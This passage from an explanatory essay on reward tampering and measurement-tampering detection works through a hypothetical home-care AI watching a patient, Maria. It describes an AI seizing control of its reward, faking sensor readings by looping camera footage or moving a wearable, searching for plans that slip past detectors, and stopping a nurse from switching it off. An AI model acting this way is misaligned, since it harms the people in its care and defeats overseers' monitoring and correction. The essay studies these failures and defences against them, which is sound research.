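- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favor of the distal one.
- Finding out which model is right costs little, whichever of them is true.
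- With a rich enough choice of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at a game that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions are needed to conclude that a system that wants control of its reward would get it despite human resistance. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about actions fails for a system that can do only a few simple things, although internet access would let it do many more. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a home-care program that can only ring a nurse or stay silent.

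Critics have mostly attacked the argument's assumptions about motivation. A monk may realise that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but decline them because they would change what he wants. Similarly, an agent could work out that looping the footage would raise its reward and still not care about reward. Cohen has replied that an agent is optimising reward, whatever its deeper motives, if it revises its idea of success according to the rewards it observes and then pursues success.

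That reply works for the agent that the paper defines. But the critics doubt that training produces such an agent, because a trained network's goals may come from whatever computations reward has strengthened, without the network ever interpreting the reward. They also note that an agent might seize control of its reward to stop further training from changing its values. An agent that cared about Maria herself could do that too, so interfering with the reward channel doesn't prove that an agent has an evidence concept.

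Another criticism is that a catastrophe doesn't follow from the six assumptions alone, even if intervention does. The argument also doesn't cover every kind of AI. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. A network that only copies what good nurses do gets no reward, so it has no source of reward to infer.

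In Maria's case, the outcome depends mostly on the assumption about bias. If pretraining biases a network strongly enough toward concepts of objects and people over concepts of the feedback, the proximal model may never gain control. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth have argued about whether pretraining creates a bias that strong.

### Turner's diamonds and Wentworth's objection

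Turner described how quite ordinary methods might train an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and presented the account as a plausible story, not a forecast. In the story, the network first learns to predict varied data, which gives it a concept of diamonds, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people. The developers then reward it for going up to diamonds.

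Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Early in training, the network already represents the nearby diamond, so a small adjustment is enough to produce something like "if there is a diamond, go towards it". To keep it from learning "go towards shiny things", the developers also present sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, and penalise it for approaching them. The network hasn't yet encountered the process that assigns rewards, so it has no concept of that process for the early rewards to strengthen. By the time it forms one, its diamond concept already produces the rewarded behaviour, so further rewards would do little to strengthen a rival concept.

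Wentworth thought most of the individual steps were right but saw a fatal flaw: the story needed perfect labels. Human labellers make mistakes, so, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, a representation of the labelling process, errors included, would fit the labels better than the intended concept, and training should strengthen that representation more.

Another participant replied that people don't end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuits, and don't even learn that they have such circuits without reading neuroscience. He said that a learning process finds it very hard to work out the distant cause of its observations, and that when labels deviate from a simple rule, networks readily memorise the exceptions and keep the rule.

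Wentworth partly accepted this and changed his argument to say that the network doesn't have to model the whole labelling process, because human errors follow simple patterns and learning one of them is enough. He cited an experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, which it could do without modelling the raters. The equivalent in Maria's house is the nurse who marks every motionless patient as peacefully asleep.

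Turner argued that early training would use the diamond concept, which is there from the beginning, rather than build a concept of the labelling process from nothing. He thought an occasional accidental reward would only slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning round near a wall. He expected the strength of the resulting interest in diamonds to vary fairly smoothly with the quality of the labels.

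Wentworth answered that a goal combines several concepts. "Approach diamonds" and "produce diamonds" are like sentences made of words the network already has, and a systematic labelling error may also take only a short sentence to describe. So one has to compare the lengths of the two sentences, not just note that the network learned the word "diamond" first.

Turner and Wentworth disagreed about how many influences end up controlling a decision. Turner expected a network to acquire many partly overlapping interests, including some in diamonds and some in reward, and thought that having more of them made it more likely that some would be what the developers wanted. Wentworth thought small advantages in matching the labels might compound until a few closely related influences dominated. Turner conceded that if the weights grew exponentially in this way, his particular story would probably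 fail even with perfect labels, but he thought the general plan could be repaired. Wentworth replied that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, since long training on varied data might be enough, as might a proxy that happened to be a more natural concept than the real target.

Turner's plan needs good feedback on the situations that come up in training. It doesn't need a grader that would be right in every situation the AI could imagine, which he considers hopeless. This distinction holds regardless of the rest of the disagreement. A nurse has to label Maria's nights well, but nobody has to write a formula for Maria's health that would be right for any conceivable footage. It is a separate question whether a goal learned from good but limited feedback stays sound when a system searches hard for plans that satisfy it.

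### Caring about sense data is not the default either

Yudkowsky claimed, as described earlier, that current methods can at best aim a system at its sense data and rewards, and that nobody knows how to aim one at things in the world. Turner answered that we know no more about how to make an agent care about sense data than about how to make it care about objects. He compares a loss function to a chisel, because it changes the network rather than stating a wish that the network then adopts. If we are uncertain what training will produce, that uncertainty applies as much to "wants a high reward" as to "wants diamonds".

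I think this symmetry is right, within limits. It means we shouldn't presume that a network will aim at pixels or at the reward number unless somebody prevents it. Reward may be a hard goal to learn, because it is abstract and the network's inputs may contain no reference to it.

But ignorance about both outcomes isn't a reason to expect the better one. The evidence concept, "looks well to whoever is checking", is an ordinary human idea rather than raw pixels or reward, and as argued earlier, a large language model very probably represents it by the end of pretraining. Turner's argument about timing depends on the intended concept having a head start. That is plausible for diamonds and an unfamiliar button-presser, but in the case of Maria and her nurse, pretraining may have supplied both concepts, so neither would have a head start.

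### Counting bits

We can make the disagreement more precise by treating training as a choice between two hypotheses about where the labels come from. If we measure complexity in bits, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability. Suppose the person concept is 20 bits simpler than the evidence concept, which is a generous assumption for Turner. It then starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

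On ordinary nights both hypotheses predict the same label, so the odds don't move. But suppose Maria is unwell one night, the footage looks fine, and the nurse writes "well". That label has a probability of 0.99 under the evidence concept and 0.01 under the person concept, so the odds shift toward the evidence concept by a factor of 99, or log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits.

| Nights when Maria is unwell but labelled "well" | Total shift in bits | Resulting odds |
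|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for the person concept |
| 1 | 6.6 | 10,592 to 1 for the person concept |
| 2 | 13.3 | 107 to 1 for the person concept |
| 3 | 19.9 | 1.08 to 1 for the person concept |
| 4 | 26.5 | 92 to 1 for the evidence concept |

Four mislabelled nights reverse a preference of a million to one. Each such night multiplies the odds against the initial preference, so even one of 60 bits, or about a billion billion to one, lasts for only nine mislabelled nights.

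The kind of mistake matters far more than the number of mistakes. If Maria is unwell and looks unwell, and the nurse hits the wrong key, that label has a probability of 0.01 under both hypotheses, so the odds don't change. Turner's accidental rewards are like this, and he is right not to worry about them. But the nurse's habit of marking motionless patients as asleep can produce labels that separate the hypotheses. If Maria is unwell on 5% of nights and lies motionless on 2% of those, this should happen about once in 1,000 nights, or four times in about 4,000. The frozen signals in the earlier example would take 800,000 nights to produce four such labels.

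The threshold is even lower under Wentworth's revised argument, because the rival could be the person concept with one exception added, "well, or lying still on camera". If the exception adds 8 bits to the concept's description, fitting two mislabelled nights saves enough bits to offset it. The resulting concept would match Maria's condition in almost every case but be wrong on the night she collapses.

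When a nurse visits on a night when Maria looks fine but finds her ill and labels the night correctly, the odds move 6.6 bits back towards the person concept. If visits correct half of the misleading nights, the shifts cancel on average and the head start remains. A few visits on misleading nights would help more than thousands of extra labels from footage.

### Why a network may not follow the calculation

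Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, makes small changes to a network's existing settings, each in the direction that most reduces the current error. It doesn't compare complete hypotheses and keep the more probable one. The order of training can therefore affect what the network learns, whereas in the calculation the same nights give the same odds in any order.

Suppose the first thousand nights contain no misleading labels and the network learns to rely on Maria's condition. Its errors are now small, so further training changes it only slightly and doesn't push it to build a detailed model of the nurse. If the developers stop there, the evidence concept may never gain influence, even if a few misleading labels would have favored it. Turner supports his emphasis on early training with experiments in which networks of different designs learned to classify the same examples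 in a similar order, and the stronger networks then learned more. Researchers could therefore plausibly study the early stages in smaller networks, but the experiments don't establish that networks learn concepts of people before concepts of how people look.

A network may also depart from the calculation by memorising exceptions. Singling out one night among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and labelling it correctly gains only 6.6, so an ideal learner would not memorise it. A large network has spare capacity and may store it anyway. That could protect the person concept, because a memorised night no longer produces an error that another concept could reduce. Memorising works less well when the same mistake recurs in slightly different forms, which is the case that worries Wentworth.

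The features a network already has can matter more than simplicity. In the invented layer described earlier, Maria's condition contributes a direction u and the signals contribute a direction v that is twice as long. If a simple weighted output is trained on ordinary nights, starting from zero, each update adds some of both directions in proportion to their lengths. The signals end up supplying four-fifths of the difference between "well" and "unwell", for the same reason that they dominated the probe. Gradient descent here produces a mixture of the two concepts, as Turner expected, but the stronger feature determines the output when they disagree. Training on a misleading label then adds weight to v and none to u.

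The fine-tuning experiments of Vafa and colleagues give some evidence about real networks. When their Othello network extended new labels to other boards, it relied more on distinctions that had helped it predict moves in pretraining than on the full state of the board. If this carries over, a home-care network will tend to extend its labels using the distinctions its earlier training used most. But the Othello labels didn't come from a labeller with regular blind spots, so the experiments don't measure how many bad labels it takes to change which distinctions a network tends to use.

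Developers could measure that for their own system by training several copies on simulated nights, planting a different number of misleading labels in each copy's training data, and running a dissociation test on the copies' reports and decisions. The calculation is a fair guide if behaviour switches after four planted labels, but if the switch takes 4,000, existing features and the order of learning mostly determine the behaviour. Developers would also need to vary when the misleading labels appear in training, since Turner's argument implies that early ones do more damage than late ones.

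### The narrow window

Wentworth's hope for alignment by default, a route to which he gave odds of 10–20%, depends on a similar balance. The feedback has to be good enough to point to the right concept, but too noisy to reveal the labelling process. In *Alignment By Default*, he warned that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He also expected most objectives people use in practice to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from what people want.

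In the bit-counting example, random label noise alone doesn't widen the window. Suppose the nurse's labels also flip at random 20% of the time. A misleading night then provides 1.2 bits on average instead of 6.5, so using up the 20-bit head start takes about 17 such nights instead of three. But the same noise cuts the information from every other informative night to less than a fifth, including the nights that distinguish "Maria is well" from "Maria's heart is fine". The network therefore needs over five times as much data to find either the right concept or the wrong one. Making the mistakes less regular does widen the window, for example by rotating nurses who have different blind spots or checking some of the nights that look fine.

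Developers could also try various objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which Wentworth thought might plausibly lead them to feedback that works. He expected deception, deliberate or not, to be the main way this could fail. Choosing systems by how well they appear to work is another round of feedback, with its own systematic errors. If the developers judge each version of the home-care system by the footage it leaves, they will favor versions that make the footage look good, even if every nurse's label was correct.

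## Testing with sensors that can be fooled

Developers who judge a system by its footage need some nights when they know Maria's condition from another source, and they have to keep that knowledge out of the training signal. Simulation makes this easy, because the tester decides whether the simulated Maria is ill before generating any sensor signals. The network trains only on those signals, and the tester uses her actual condition just for scoring.

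Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four tests of this type in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome. In a wider untrusted set, all the measurements can read "good" even when the outcome is bad. The training procedure gets the measurements from both sets but not the true outcomes from the untrusted set. In Maria's case, the trusted set would contain nights simple enough for the developers to rule out tampering, and the untrusted set would include nights when the system did things nobody could understand.

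If even one signal reads "unwell", somebody can go and check on Maria. The hard cases are the nights when every signal reads "well", so Roger and colleagues scored their detectors only on examples of this kind. An example is *genuine* if the outcome really is good and *fake* if it isn't. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine example above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For an upper bound, they also trained detectors on the true outcomes, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

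### Four ways to fool the measurements

| Data set | True outcome | Measurements | How they can all be wrong | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a Python list after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The vault's highest shine, its highest hardness and its printed contents | The code removes the diamond, then adds decoys or rewrites the functions that do the measuring | Programs built from 29 simple action templates that never cause tampering |
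| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earns its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking transactions | The AI fakes the website, intercepts the calls and invents customers | Stories in very simple language, from a narrower set of prompts |
| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions on the list trigger similar changes | Lists that never trigger those similar changes |
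| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The program passes every test but is wrong for other inputs | Programs of up to four lines, leaving out wrong ones that pass some tests |

In one fake diamond example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two functions so that the shine always reads 5 and the printed contents always include a diamond. The robber then takes the real diamond, and all three measurements still read "good". In a simpler case from the function data, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, yet passes its only tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

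The diamond data had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake. The researchers could determine the truth exactly by running the code. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find, and judged whether the AI had really made the money. A detector's score on the stories therefore measures agreement with GPT-4's judgement, which could be wrong.

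### Detecting fakes without the true outcomes

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict each measurement and whether all of them would be good. As one simple baseline, they used this model's confidence as the score, in case it was more certain when nothing odd was going on. For another, they trained a model only on trusted examples. In a third approach, they froze the measurement predictor and trained a new probe on its activity, again using only trusted examples.

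The more elaborate methods also used the untrusted set. The most successful, probing for evidence of tampering, relied on botched attempts at tampering. If the wearable shows no pulse while the camera shows a cheerful woman, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. They then applied it to examples whose measurements all looked good, hoping that successful tampering would resemble botched tampering inside the predictor.

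Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples with good measurements. The untrusted group mixes genuine and fake examples, and the overseer can't tell which are which. The method works if the fakes differ more from the trusted examples than the genuine ones do.

In probing after concept erasure, the researchers tried to remove the evidence concept. They took the average activity on untrusted examples whose measurements were all good and subtracted the average for the rest. They then removed the resulting direction from the activity and used the trusted set to train a probe on what remained.

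The invented layer from earlier, h = a + W·u + S·v, shows how this could work. Suppose the untrusted set has four genuine nights for every fake one, plus nights when Maria is unwell and the signals are bad. The direction to remove is then v + 0.8u. After removing it, the remaining score, in units of the length of u, is 0 for ordinary unwell nights, 0.19 for genuine nights and −0.74 for fake ones. A probe that learns to give high scores to trusted "well" nights will therefore give low scores to fakes. But 0.19 is a weak signal to learn from if the activity is noisy. If fakes outnumber genuine nights four to one, the score for genuine nights rises to 0.80. This fits the diamond data, where this method beat the others when fakes were common relative to genuine examples.

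Exclusion fine-tuning trains the network to predict individual measurements on all examples. It also trains an overall "all good" output, but not on untrusted examples whose measurements were all good. If the network computes the true outcome and clues to tampering separately, the clues don't improve the overall output's accuracy in training, so that output may end up depending only on the true outcome.

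### How well the detectors worked

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond data. The probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four techniques came close to the upper bound and in another that none did. The success of exclusion fine-tuning is hard to attribute to the theory behind it, because training only the overall output, without the individual measurements on the excluded examples, scored 0.90.

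On the stories, a probe trained on the true outcomes, which served as the upper bound, was nearly perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best of the other methods but did much worse. The simple baselines either failed or tended to rank fakes above genuine examples. On text properties, the tampering probe clearly beat the baselines but fell well short of the upper bound. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines, and the models predicted both the test results and the truth poorly.

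The stories are the best evidence here that a network can separate a real outcome from a measured one. A simple probe could read the difference from the network's activity, even though training had rewarded only predictions of the measurements. But there was no reliable way to find that information without knowing the real outcomes. We should expect this if a network has both a concept of the person and a concept of the evidence, and the available labels don't distinguish between the two.

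Some of the scores might be high only because stories about cheating read differently from stories about honest work. Roger and colleagues tried to prevent this by including stories about AIs that really make money through hacking or identity theft, and about outsiders who try to make a successful AI look like a failure. In the diamond data, they replaced the ordinary Python words and symbols with random letters, and the detectors scored about as well as before. The models therefore seem to have relied mostly on patterns unrelated to what they learned about code in pretraining, so a score of 0.93 on this data is weak evidence of a general concept of a diamond.

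A detector can itself learn a concept of the evidence. In a variation on the stories, the researchers added a statement to each one about whether the auditor would find signs of tampering, and the tampering probe failed. They suggest that it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred. Some versions that retrained the whole network still scored 0.90 to 0.95.

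Even a score of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds when tampering is rare. Suppose all the signals look good on 10,000 nights, 10 of which are fake. If the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the fakes means also flagging about a third of the genuine nights, which leads to roughly 3,300 visits to find nine or ten fakes. Limiting false alarms to 1% of genuine nights reduces this to about 100 visits, but finds only four of the ten fakes.

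*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, which introduced the benchmark, argues that detecting tampering is a special case of training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and more likely to be solvable than the general problem. One reason is that conflicting signals can point to tampering. Honest care for Maria may fail, but it won't normally make the camera and the wearable disagree.

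### Training two classifiers to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, argue instead that if two concepts fit every labelled example, one should learn both and choose between them afterwards. They train several classifiers on the same labelled data and then run them on new, unlabelled examples. They select the new examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. The classifiers can still agree on the rest.

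For Maria, the labelled data would come from trusted nights, when "she is well" and "her signals look good" are always both true or both false. The new data would include some nights with tampering. If the method works, one classifier learns to track whether Maria is well and another learns to track whether her signals look good. A nurse then visits her on a few of the nights when the classifiers disagree, which is enough to identify the one that tracks her health.

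Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. But their method needs an estimate of the minimum rate at which the concepts disagree on new data. In their tests on six other data sets, a version that assumed at least 50% disagreement did poorly when the real rate was lower. A version that assumed at least 10% did better than the other methods when the real rate was 10%, but its performance dropped as disagreement became more common. If somebody tampers on one night in 1,000, even 10% is a hundred times too high, and the method would have to make the classifiers disagree on nights when the concepts agree. The method also assumes that human concepts correspond to natural gaps in the data, which Daniels and colleagues support by appealing to natural abstraction. Otherwise, the two classifiers could split over something irrelevant,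 such as whether Maria's curtains are open.

### Good readings for unusual reasons

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why a network predicts a good reading. The first step is to explain why the cameras show a diamond when the diamond really is safe. The second is to check whether the same explanation applies when the network predicts another good picture. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the picture is the same but the explanation fails, because the picture no longer depends on the diamond staying where it was.

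ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple case. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Scientists who have never heard of gliders have two sensors, A and B, placed 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

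A network trained to predict the sensors reproduces the pattern. If it does this by filling a large grid at random and running the rules, an explanation might be that gliders sometimes appear by chance and meet nothing on the way from A to B. A rough calculation from these two facts gives a rate of 0.004%, forty times the rate for coincidences. When the pattern turns up again, one can check whether a glider appeared in the network's simulation and whether its path was clear. If either check fails, the sensors fired by coincidence or for some other reason.

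A full explanation would include rarer causes too. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. The scientists can require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and flag a new case if any such explanation doesn't cover it. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99%, so they would always flag a case caused by an acorn. The same rule could flag a case caused by a machine built to fool the scientists, provided such machines account for no more than 0.1% of the correlation.

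Maria's signals have a similar correlation. In the earlier example with three signals that are each 95% accurate, all three read "well" on about 43% of nights. Unrelated signals that each read "well" half the time would do so on 12.5%. On trusted nights, Maria's signals agree because a healthy woman's body produces the pulse, the picture and the messages. If the footage is a loop and the neighbour has the wearable on, that reason doesn't apply, so the system should flag the night even though every signal looks normal. The system can be set up to do this without any examples of tampering.

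But suppose a new drug keeps Maria well. A detector that checks the whole chain of events might flag her recovery because its cause is unusual. ARC has the same trouble with a "glider gun", a structure that produces real gliders in an unusual way. Its tentative solution, which it wasn't sure would work, is to point to the latest common cause of the signals, which for Maria is the state of her body and not whatever made her well. One would look for an explanation of why the signals usually agree, why the wearable reads "well" tonight, and why the camera does. If some such explanation leaves tonight's agreement unexplained, the night is suspicious. A looped recording and a borrowed pulse explain the two readings separately, without involving Maria, whereas with the new drug both explanations go through her body.

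Every night has something rare about it. If tonight has a thunderstorm at 3:12 in the morning, an explanation restricted to nights without such a storm would cover almost all the training data but not tonight. Restrictions like this would make every night count as suspicious, so ARC hopes to exclude explanations that contain irrelevant ones.

### Obstacles to ARC's plan

A former ARC researcher set out several doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, part of a 2025 series on the organisation's agenda. His most basic concern is that nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. He also worries about false alarms. If a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own, the diamond is safe, even though nothing like this happened in training. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude camera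 tampering. He expected false alarms even when a robber used a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish, and they could hardly settle the disagreement without an algorithm to test.

Proponents of anomaly detection have a partial answer. If enough effort lets people rule out tampering, they can build a trusted set broad enough to make flagging everything outside it practical. That seems reasonable for Maria, whose nights are mostly alike, but it helps less with a system whose main value lies in doing things nobody has seen before.

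ARC's own plan for harmless surprises uses the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. Suppose a system plans to replace both the camera feed and the wearable's readings. If we delete the second step, the camera shows Maria asleep while the wearable shows no pulse. Deleting half of an honest plan to care for her might leave her ill, but both signals would show that she was ill. So we could use a predictor to work out what the signals would show after various deletions, and treat any contradiction as a sign of tampering.

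The essay calls this idea clever but raises four problems. Nobody has worked out how to delete parts of an explanation, and it is unclear how the idea connects to the rest of ARC's theory. The number of possible deletions is enormous (a plan with 20 steps has over a million subsets), although the author thinks an efficient search could probably handle this. A system might also hire someone to do the tampering, and deleting the hiring would remove all of the tampering. Deleting parts of the explanation rather than parts of the plan is supposed to deal with this, but the author never understood how that would work.

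His last problem arises when someone else attacks an honest system's sensors. If a burglar tries to disable both sensors and the system protects both, deleting half of its defence leaves one sensor working and the other disabled. The signals then contradict each other, and the test counts this against the system. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Roger and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with their own use of conflicting measurements. The problem might be manageable in Maria's house, since few people have a motive to fake her pulse, but the system's designers would still have to deal with a relative who switches off the camera for privacy.

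He is more optimistic about a cruder experiment, which adds noise to a system's internal activity to see whether signs of tampering appear. The experiment needs no theory of explanation.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Researchers can already test simpler anomaly detectors by building models with a known fault. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" models, which answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice but use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The tester knows the right answer in both cases and can look for signs of it inside the network when the output is wrong.

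Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended these tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. A detector could do well on the original data by noticing that the prompt didn't mention Alice, so they used 16 names for each type of character. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with different names. This usually made detection harder, often much harder.

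The researchers tested many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A typical detector records the network's average activity on trusted examples and how much it varies in each direction, then flags inputs that produce activity unusually far from that average. Its training data contains no Bob examples. Across tasks, this method averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Another method reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama when unlabelled test examples were added to its training data.

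The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these scores show. Each is a mean over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned to behave differently for Bob on all four tasks, so the failures on sentiment aren't due to that behavior being absent. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that none works across all models and tasks.

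They also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer. On Mistral, the method based on average activity scored 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the answers differed. So it was detecting that the model was in Bob mode, whether or not the answer was wrong. A detector like this in Maria's house might flag every night the system relies on the camera, even when the camera is right.

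The closest attempt to read truth itself was a probe trained on automatically generated misconceptions and correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral and did slightly worse than chance on addition. Even so, the correct computation may well have survived somewhere in the network, because the models often learned to answer correctly first and only later to answer differently for Bob. But a probe for common misconceptions won't necessarily respond to a wrong sum, and the tester was using it to tell Bob's questions from Alice's rather than to answer them.

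A better way to check the home-care system would be to train a probe on honest reports about Maria's condition, then apply it in contexts where the developers have trained the system to repeat a nurse's mistakes. If the probe gives Maria's true condition while the report gives the nurse's conclusion, the network represents the two separately. The developers would need to vary the nurse's name and writing style, for the same reason that Johnston and colleagues needed more than one Alice.

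### Reading a pass or a fail

When a detector does well, the network's activity contains something that distinguishes genuine from fake examples of the types in the test. The tester must then rule out shortcuts like names and style, and then test the system's decisions separately. If the detector fails but a probe trained on the true outcomes succeeds, as with the stories, the information is there and the tester needs a better method or some true labels. If both fail, the network may lack the information, or hold it in a form that the probe can't read. If the network predicts the measurements themselves poorly, as with the programs, a more capable network might give a different result.

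Roger and colleagues also tested their diamond detectors on tampering actions that they had left out of training, and the scores were about the same. This is encouraging, but the researchers note that none of their tests included an attempt to evade the detectors.

A system that searches through many plans is more likely to find one that evades a detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tampering plans. If a system picks one such plan at random, it has a 5% chance of escaping notice. If it can generate 100 sufficiently different plans and check them against a good model of the detector, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers run the same search when they discard every plan the detector flags and keep the highest-scoring one that remains.

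Training a system against a detector can also leave the detector with fewer useful examples to learn from. The best method in the benchmark learns from partial tampering, which fools only some of the sensors. A system that loses reward when its sensors disagree will produce fewer of these cases, leaving mostly honest work and tampering that fools every sensor. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create partial tampering by hand, or training a copy of the system to tamper in a safe environment. In Maria's case, a tester could reward such a copy for fooling the detector on simulated nights, retrain the detector on the tampering it finds, and measure how quickly a new copy fools the retrained detector.

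## What optimization pressure does to a learned concept

Suppose the feedback on Maria's nights was good, and the home-care network now chooses plans using a concept that gives the right answer on every ordinary night. A capable system will also consider unusual plans. As optimization pressure grows, meaning a search or training process selects harder for a high score, the system may come to tamper with the sensors in two ways.

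If training has tied the system's goal to the evidence concept, looping Maria's footage is a good way to achieve that goal, and a better planner will find it sooner. Looping the footage scores poorly if the goal is tied to the person concept instead, but that concept will still be inaccurate for some plans, and a search that compares enough of them will find some that score well while leaving Maria ill. Researchers have a fairly convincing remedy for goals tied to the evidence, but it helps much less with errors in a concept.

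### An agent that can write its own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a filter called the delusion box between an idealised agent and its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged.

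A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, which arrives as part of the observation. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence. Using the box to set the reward to 1 is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of P.

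That threshold is about 0.67 if honest care for Maria would earn an average of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it would earn 0.9. Higher rewards for honest care make the agent wait until it is surer before using the box, but it can become surer by exploring. They don't stop it from using the box unless honest care already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. One has a goal defined as a pattern of observations, so it uses the box to fake the pattern if that is quicker. The other has the goal of predicting its observations correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world that way. Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments, and give full proofs only where they could find them.

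A reinforcement-learning agent that deludes itself can still be dangerous, because it replaces only its reward and still receives all its other information, so it can go on planning. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simple case, the best policy for a reward-maximiser with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. A home-care system with a perfect fake score would likewise have a reason to stop the nurse from switching it off.

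### Scoring plans by their effect on Maria

The remedy is to have the agent predict what each plan would do to the world and score that outcome, instead of scoring the signals it expects to receive. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from the example of his own dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model rather than about anything he could see. He proposed building agents that work the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 when he isn't.

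Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast into two formulas. An agent that maximises reward gives an action a the value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

where s is the resulting state of the world, r is the reward the agent would observe, and the sum covers all combinations of the two. An agent with a utility function u over states uses

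V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

The observed reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so a plan gains nothing by changing it.

Here are three invented plans for a night when Maria is ill.

| Plan | Chance that she is well tomorrow | Chance that her signals look good tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Call the nurse | 80% | 80% |
| Strap the wearable to the neighbour and loop the footage | 30% | 99% |
| Do both | 80% | 99% |

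An agent that scores plans by Maria's signals will tamper with her wearable, and will also call the nurse only if that takes no extra effort. An agent that scores plans by her health will reject the plan of only tampering. But calling the nurse is equally good for Maria tomorrow whether or not the agent also tampers, so this agent needs another reason to leave the wearable where it is.

Hibbard's first example gives an agent a reason not to tamper with its observations. The environment has three yes-or-no variables, which follow a fixed cycle except for a 1% chance of a random flip at each step. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches a variable that it can't observe directly. It could overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the cycle after the next flip and score fewer points, so it doesn't. Similarly, fooling the wearable would make the home-care system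 worse at noticing if Maria deteriorated next week. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears if the environment is perfectly predictable, because an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. He also shows only that particular agents avoid deluding themselves, not that a broad class of agents does.

A reward-maximiser's need for information can also keep it from corrupting signals, but only those it relies on. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this restraint disappears when the agent and the reward program use separate observations. If the score comes from the wearable while the system plans with its own camera, the system can fake the pulse without losing any information it uses.

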